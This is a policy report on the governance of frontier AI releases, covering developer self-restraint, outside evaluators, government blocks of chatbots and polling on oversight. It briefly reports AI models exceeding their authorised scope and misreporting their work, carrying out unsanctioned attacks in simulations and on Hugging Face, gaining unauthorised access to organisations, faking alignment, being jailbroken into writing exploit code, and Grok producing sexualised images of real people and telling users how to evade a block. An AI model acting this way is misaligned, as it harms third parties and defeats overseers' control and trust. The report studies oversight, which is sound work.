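On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, a clear recent example of a developer stopping its own model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. The new model was less prone to giving up than earlier ones.

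OpenAI's public explanation attributes the decision to the company and does not name a board or committee. The Safety and Security Committee may have taken part, but nothing published shows that it did. The case therefore shows that a developer's management can restrain itself, but provides little evidence about whether management would obey an overseer who disagreed with it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes OpenAI's decision to scrap the model as "seemingly unilateral" and gives the company credit for it, since the announcement came a day before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But he considers it negligent to let any private company decide whether such a model is safe enough, because rivals can profit from each delay and may be less careful. He also points to GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. On the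 day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI itself set and applied the standard by which it released GPT-6 Astra and withheld Astra 6.1.

Self-interest may explain part of the decision. Business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so this safety failure is also a product defect. A model that served its buyers perfectly while endangering other people would be a harder test. OpenAI also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it gave up a launch date but kept most of its investment.

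### Outside evaluators with employee access

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters investigated what followed in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

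Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only removed confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture remain closed to them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The arrangement is the highest of three levels:

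| Level | Evaluator named in October 2026 | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | One narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Middle | None | More internal information | Their findings, with limited redactions |
| Highest | METR | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment can see | Their findings, with limited redactions |

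Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants evaluators skilled enough to notice when a test fails because a model is only pretending to be aligned. The company compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Bank examiners can also call on an agency that can issue orders, while neither CNA nor Infobae reports that METR can delay or stop a release.

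METR's influence therefore depends on publication. A warning before a launch could alarm customers, employees and legislators, and METR's right to protest about redactions makes it harder for Anthropic to hide such a warning. Timing may decide whether this works, because a finding published a month after a release cannot prevent it. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers accept timely publication and private interviews with staff.

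By mid-October, Anthropic had a team in place, while Reuters described only negotiations and standard practice at OpenAI. After an earlier review of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Researchers said the main conclusions did not change. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. The September White House accord also calls for independent reviews but does not explain how to conduct them.

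### Fair procedure and the right to decide

Even if an evaluator were completely free to publish, the company would still make the final decision. Abiri argues that no improvement in a company's procedures can fully solve this problem. Companies such as Meta copy public institutions by writing rules in legal language, hearing appeals and publishing reasoned opinions. He accepts that this makes their decisions less arbitrary and teaches them to justify themselves in public. But it legitimises how they use their power without establishing why they should have it. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo made a similar point in 2016, writing that fair procedures cannot change the fact that companies' authority does not come from the consent of the governed.

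If a developer's own board withdrew a popular medical assistant after a careful hearing, a patient could agree that the hearing was fair and still ask who authorised the board to decide. Abiri proposes connecting company rules to a political community. Legislatures could set binding limits on the rules, regulators could write them jointly with companies, and affected people could have a formal way to challenge them.

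Yoshino and Lemos agree that legislation is necessary, but they expect it to lag behind each generation of models. In the meantime, they want developers to create independent bodies that decide particular cases and publish their reasons. The developer could not withdraw the funding. Members would come from many parts of the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

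Their proposal partly meets Abiri's objection, because the body would apply standards that the company cannot rewrite for convenience. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which governments negotiated and many legislatures approved. Nossel wants Anthropic to use the same law to give users of its Claude models a right to an explanation and an appeal when a model refuses a request or causes harm. She points out that Anthropic's 80-page "constitution", which describes the values it wants Claude to have, offers users neither.

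Human rights law is a better guide to such complaints than to a decision about release. It protects both life and access to information, but sets no tolerable probability of catastrophe. The Oversight Board also mostly judges existing posts whose content everyone can read. A body that blocked a model before release could not always publish its evidence safely, so its reasoned decisions might persuade fewer people.

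Abiri has not shown how much the public's view of authorisation affects compliance. The effect may depend on who has to comply. At OpenAI in 2023 the decisive group was the staff, who might have accepted the directors' decision if they had trusted the directors, even without a legislature's authorisation. Users and voters don't personally know the people in charge, so formal authorisation may matter more to them. A company board might therefore persuade a developer's engineers to stop a model but struggle to persuade the public that it had the right to do so.

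### Commitments that a company cannot revoke alone

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the promises of frontier developers. Rost judges the promises the weakest of the six in institutional design, though they are the rules that operate in practice for the most capable models. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but the low rating fits the fact that companies can usually rewrite such promises.

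Some commitments are harder to undo because somebody else must agree, or can go to court:

| Commitment | What prevents the company from revoking it alone | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Money already in the Oversight Board's trust | Meta cannot take it back | Whether Meta will pay more when it runs out |
| The Oversight Board's charter | Amendments need the agreement of the trustees and the Board | Meta can still change its content policies freely |
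| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Managers cannot abolish it without the trustees or a supermajority of shareholders | The size of the supermajority |
| The power of OpenAI's committee to halt a release | OpenAI made commitments to two state attorneys general | Whether they would act on a breach |

The legal form of a company gives weaker protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and those shareholders lose money when a model stays off the market. METR's access to Anthropic seems easier to withdraw than any commitment in the table, since Anthropic chose METR and could presumably replace it. A public quarrel would embarrass the company, though.

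Altman could not legally remove OpenAI's directors in 2023, but they gave up their positions because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Legal protection therefore helps an overseer more against managers who try to weaken it quietly than against employees and investors who openly act together. The attorneys general are outsiders who own no shares and cannot be hired away by a competitor. They can ask a court to enforce OpenAI's commitments, but they would first have to learn that the company had overruled its committee, which is difficult while the committee's proceedings are confidential.

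## Government blocks on AI models from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, several governments blocked AI models without the developers' consent, using privacy, online content and export laws that legislators had written for other purposes. Most of the developers complied, but they risked losing markets or licences, or having their executives detained, if they refused, so their compliance is ambiguous evidence of legitimacy.

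### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used an emergency power under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The Garante's published reasons were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and could have challenged the order in an Italian court.

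The order concerned data, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing what users typed, so it blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, including a clearer privacy notice and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

Compliance cost OpenAI very little revenue. When the Garante fined it 15 million euros in December 2024, OpenAI said it would appeal and that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than a million euros. Defying the order would have risked a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and trouble with every other European privacy regulator. OpenAI would probably have complied even if its managers thought the Garante had no right to regulate chatbots.

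People quickly found ways around the block but lost working time doing so, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block began and then recovered. Google searches for ways around internet blocks increased, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

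Later studies found smaller or more mixed effects. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two researchers used a larger sample and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates the immediate productivity loss at 8.7 per cent and reports that Italian searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and fell afterwards, though the searches were not limited to programmers. An effective block might have reduced productivity by more than any of these estimates, because some Italians in the data were probably still using ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, also stayed available.

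### Italy and DeepSeek, 2025

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

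The Garante used the same legal power as in 2023 and again published its reasons, but DeepSeek did not negotiate a quick return as OpenAI had. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website initially remained accessible. The order covered only data that DeepSeek itself handled, but DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service the day before the order.

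OpenAI accepted that it had to deal with the Garante, while DeepSeek denied that the regulator had jurisdiction over it. This difference may have had little to do with the quality of the regulator's procedure, since a company with no staff and hardly any revenue in Italy had little to fear from an Italian fine. A year later, however, DeepSeek agreed with Italy's competition authority to give users clearer warnings about false answers.

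### Restrictions on Grok, January 2026

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and some children to make them appear undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week, all under their laws on online content. Indonesia's communications minister called the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator said it had sent X and xAI two notices that month and that they had responded by relying mainly on users to report abuse.

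Internet providers carried out the blocks, so the governments did not need xAI's cooperation. The blocks were also easy to evade. Grok's automated account on X posted that users could get around the Malaysian block with a virtual private network or by changing their settings.

xAI negotiated with the three governments. Access returned in the Philippines on 21 January, in Malaysia on 23 January and in Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised or introduced new safeguards. In mid-January X had said that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. But British and Californian authorities had opened investigations that same week, and X has more to lose in those markets. The Asian governments may therefore have got what they wanted partly because larger markets wanted it too.

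### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence.

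The department acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

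Government officials say they first tried to persuade Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

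Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Its later tests supported this, as every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in a reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute had also announced on 9 June that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

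The order came in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect without public consultation. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) adds that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

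### Why a limit on foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, but it did not forbid Americans in the country to use the models. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a foreign student in Boston, for example, would still have had access. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

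Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company may build a model into internal tools that send requests to the developer automatically. Anthropic could then see the customer's account, but not which employee had asked the question. The order was already in force and a single mistake might have broken the law, so the only safe response was to switch both models off for everybody.

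A longer deadline might have allowed a narrower block. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to screen every user. The original order also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

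Users could not get around the shutdown with a virtual private network (VPN), because Anthropic ran the models on its own systems and cut off everyone. A worldwide shutdown is much harder to circumvent than a national block like Italy's on ChatGPT, which Italians could evade by using a VPN to appear to be in a neighbouring country where the service still ran.

### How the order ended

Talks began immediately. The letter of 26 June allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and said that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026).

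On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also wrongly flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future launches. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

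Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says researchers there tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had considered inadequate. They may also have considered the Amazon report serious, but the government has not published their assessment. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

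### The untested legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers questioned why a power aimed at particular countries should apply to all Canadians and Britons.

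They also questioned whether using a model counts as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees its weights or source code. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not yet cover such access.

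Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, since a model's answers might themselves be controlled information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled answers. The government could also argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

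No judge has settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it annulled, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An affected company can normally appeal to the head of the export control bureau, but that official works under Lutnick, who signed the order. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

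Meanwhile the government has extended the disputed theory. On 15 November the export control bureau issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This time the bureau announced the rule openly and allowed 60 days for comment, which shows that it can use a public procedure when it chooses to.

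### Voluntary rules and the threat behind them

Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary approach. The president's executive order of 2 June, which created the 30-day review framework, disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out. Under the framework, developers and officials would jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access.

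After the Anthropic order, the government also influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The law firm Mayer Brown describes a launch on 26 June that matches it, but does not name the developer. At the government's request, the developer released its new models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider release. Also on 26 June, Lutnick approved the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. Federal officials thus had a say in who received the newest models from two developers, through a licence for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

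At the hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order. A request that comes with such a warning is hard to call voluntary. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought the review sensible, but its main rival had also just lost two products overnight.

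On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further accord, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on their boards. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, so a developer that broke it would face no penalty under the accord, though the government could still use export controls.

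### Published criteria or speed and secrecy

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these arrangements spell out the companies' duties but leave the government's power almost unlimited. The executive can take a model off the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a stated threshold or applying set criteria, and the company has no way to appeal. Emil Michael, a senior defence official who helps lead the president's task force on advanced AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could punish a developer whose model he considered politically biased and cite safety as the reason.

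Cato goes too far when it claims that a company cannot turn to the courts, since a customer did sue. But the rest of its complaint has support in both parties. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he had used, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other public models had the same abilities. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks who decides when access can return. Lutnick had announced no test for restoring access when he ordered the block.

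The history between Anthropic and the government made the lack of criteria more damaging. The two were already in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. When the order came, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Even if the officials who wrote the order cared only about security, Anthropic's staff had good reason to suspect otherwise. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes observers who blamed Anthropic instead, because it had advertised how dangerous its own technology was.

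A government may have good reasons to act quickly and say little. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and a public explanation could show attackers what to try. Advance notice might also encourage hostile users to exploit the model before it went offline. The export control bureau has is-informed letters because consultation on a new rule can take months, and it had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though he allows that it may have been misguided or disproportionate.

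This argument is much stronger for withholding details from the public than from Anthropic, which already had the model and needed the details to fix it. It also applies mainly to the first days of an emergency. The government could have published a redacted explanation after Anthropic fixed the flaw. Italy's Garante had shown in 2023 that an authority can act first and still give its reasons immediately, though a privacy violation was easier to explain without helping criminals.

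### The European AI Office

The European Union has the kind of published statute that Cato finds missing in the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, then evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or make the developer withdraw or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission must act by formal decision, which the developer can challenge in the EU's courts.

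So far, the AI Office is publicly known only to have requested information. It sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

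The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. A spokesman said that these were "simple" requests and that dialogue with the companies continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that these concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

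Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the models were still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. A company could lawfully resist by contesting this interpretation in court, which might delay the office's first serious case by years.

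The AI Office has not yet blocked anything, which is partly why it has not been accused of acting arbitrarily. No company has had to choose between obeying it and keeping an important product on the European market. Both developers had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests some willingness to cooperate, but answering questions requires little of them. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

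### Reasons for obedience

If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused an informal request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, then obeyed the formal June order about the same model within hours. The officials and their concern had not changed much, but the order carried criminal penalties. Fear of punishment, the deterrence model's explanation, fits the change in Anthropic's response well, but so does respect for law, since a manager can feel bound by a legal order and free to decline a request.

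Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should have power to block models that such assessments found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He thus accepted that the government could have the right to block his company's models, then obeyed an order that, in his company's view, did not meet his conditions. The case is good evidence that a powerful state can secure compliance without persuading the company that its decision was fair, but it is little evidence of whether a small agency could do the same.

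Anthropic had other reasons to give way. It had filed confidentially to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and a fight over criminal penalties might have frightened investors. OpenAI had similar commercial reasons to accept the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek had much less at stake in Italy and denied that the Garante could regulate it. Across these cases, a developer's readiness to comply was more closely related to how much it stood to lose from a fight with the government than to the quality of the government's procedure. With so few cases, the pattern could be chance, and none of the companies has let researchers see its internal discussions.

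Users had less reason to comply than developers, since most faced no penalty and many could evade a local block. Their behaviour in Italy and Malaysia suggests that publishing the reason for a block is not enough to make people give up a tool they like, even when the developer complies.

| | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Grok, Southeast Asia, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, US, 2026 |
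|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Privacy regulator | Privacy regulator | Governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Commerce Department | Federal government, by request |
| Law | EU privacy law | EU privacy law | Laws on online content | Export controls | None; voluntary framework |
| Published reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in official statements | None in the order; officials commented later | Few |
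| Appeal | To an Italian court | To an Italian court | Through national courts; xAI negotiated instead | Very limited; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | No order to appeal against |
| Who complied | OpenAI | DeepSeek disputed jurisdiction; app left the stores | Internet providers; xAI added safeguards | Anthropic, for all users | OpenAI |
| Who evaded it | Users, through VPNs and Tor | Users of the website and of copies hosted elsewhere | Users, through VPNs and changed settings | No known large-scale evasion | None known |
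| How it ended | Service back after four weeks, on conditions | No quick settlement | Access back within about three weeks, on conditions | Lifted after 18 days; Commerce can reimpose it | OpenAI described the limit as temporary |

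## Public support for blocking AI models, and the problem of visible mistakes

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that the government should be able to stop dangerous AI models, yet users in Italy and Malaysia evaded blocks on chatbots. Both can be true because polls about AI mix three attitudes: fear of the technology, support for a rule against unsafe models, and loyalty to the institution that applies the rule. A body that withdraws a popular model depends most on that loyalty, but pollsters have measured it less than the other two attitudes.

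### Support for a power to block

The most direct evidence comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, about a week after the US government's order against Anthropic. Eighty per cent supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

The question assumed somebody had already found the risk, so it does not show how people would react if experts disagreed. Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Only 49 per cent chose the government, while 16 per cent chose the companies and 35 per cent were not sure. A dispute seems to make people much less certain, although the question about blocking apparently offered no "not sure" option.

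The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much poll results depend on the question. The institute, which advocates AI safety policies, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels just before the June order. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. When asked to choose, 65 per cent preferred required government review and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a lighter approach, by 68 to 20 per cent. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 72 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release.

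Fewer questions mention what people might give up for safety. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in September 2026, 81 per cent put safety before innovation, but 69 per cent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). When a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month asked people to choose, 73 per cent preferred safe and responsible development and 23 per cent preferred staying ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But falling behind a foreign rival affects people less personally than losing a tool they use for work.

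### Fear of AI and trust in its overseers

People who fear AI do not necessarily support regulating it. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 65 per cent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 57 per cent of all adults, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet only 50 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory review, compared with 65 per cent overall. The polls used different samples and questions, but they suggest that some young people dislike AI's effect on society without wanting the government to check each model. Half of all adults in the October poll also said that AI was good for them personally, so many people who worry about AI could lose something if a model were blocked.

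Trust in the government as a regulator is much lower than support for rules. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of 1,005 registered voters surveyed in January 2026 lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, however, 57 per cent were confident. The overall figure had hardly changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president, so Democratic voters may have lost confidence as Republican voters gained it.

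When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 56 per cent of respondents said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Thirty per cent trusted the government more, and 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found a similar gap in a survey of 2,000 US adults from spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or more. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often answered "none of the above". The researchers treat this answer as no opinion, though it could also mean distrust of every option. Among people who chose an option, more than half preferred a partnership between countries or between government and business.

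| Attitude | Question, in substance | Result in the United States, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad | The Pulse of NH |
| Support for a rule | Should the federal government have authority to block a risky system? | 80% in favour | Verasight |
| Trust in an institution | Are you confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly? | 36% have at least some confidence | Fox News |
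| Loyalty to an institution | Should an AI regulator keep its powers after decisions that most people dislike? | No known poll | None |

Confidence in an institution is a poor measure of loyalty to it because confidence mostly follows current performance, as Gibson and colleagues found for the Supreme Court. Pollsters could adapt the researchers' questions about abolishing or weakening the Court to ask about an AI regulator, but respondents would have to imagine one, because no U.S. AI regulator has a record of blocking models.

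### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features independently, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

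Safety mattered most. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national regulation were only about a quarter as strong, and they differed by country:

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
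|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Strong | Governments | International |
| United Kingdom | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker | Slightly companies | International |
| South Africa | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |

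An international body would therefore have the least support in the United States and China, which host the leading developers. The same survey shows that people can support rules without trusting those who would apply them. Seeing AI as risky predicted whether respondents thought it required regulation, but trust in government did not.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether the regulator was independent, whether it could block a model or whether a company could appeal. Their respondents also chose between proposals and did not have to accept a decision they disliked. In a closer test, researchers would tell regular users of an AI model that a regulator had withdrawn it, and would vary the reasons and the regulator's independence. They would then ask the users whether they accepted the decision or wanted to take away the regulator's powers. No such published experiment is known.

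### The midterm elections of November 2026

In an NBC News exit poll at the midterm elections, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other outlets describe the question as covering both AI and data centres, so the combined 56 per cent does not separate concern about AI models from concern about data centres. The issue ranked last of the five in the survey, behind concerns such as corruption and the cost of living, according to Head Topics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

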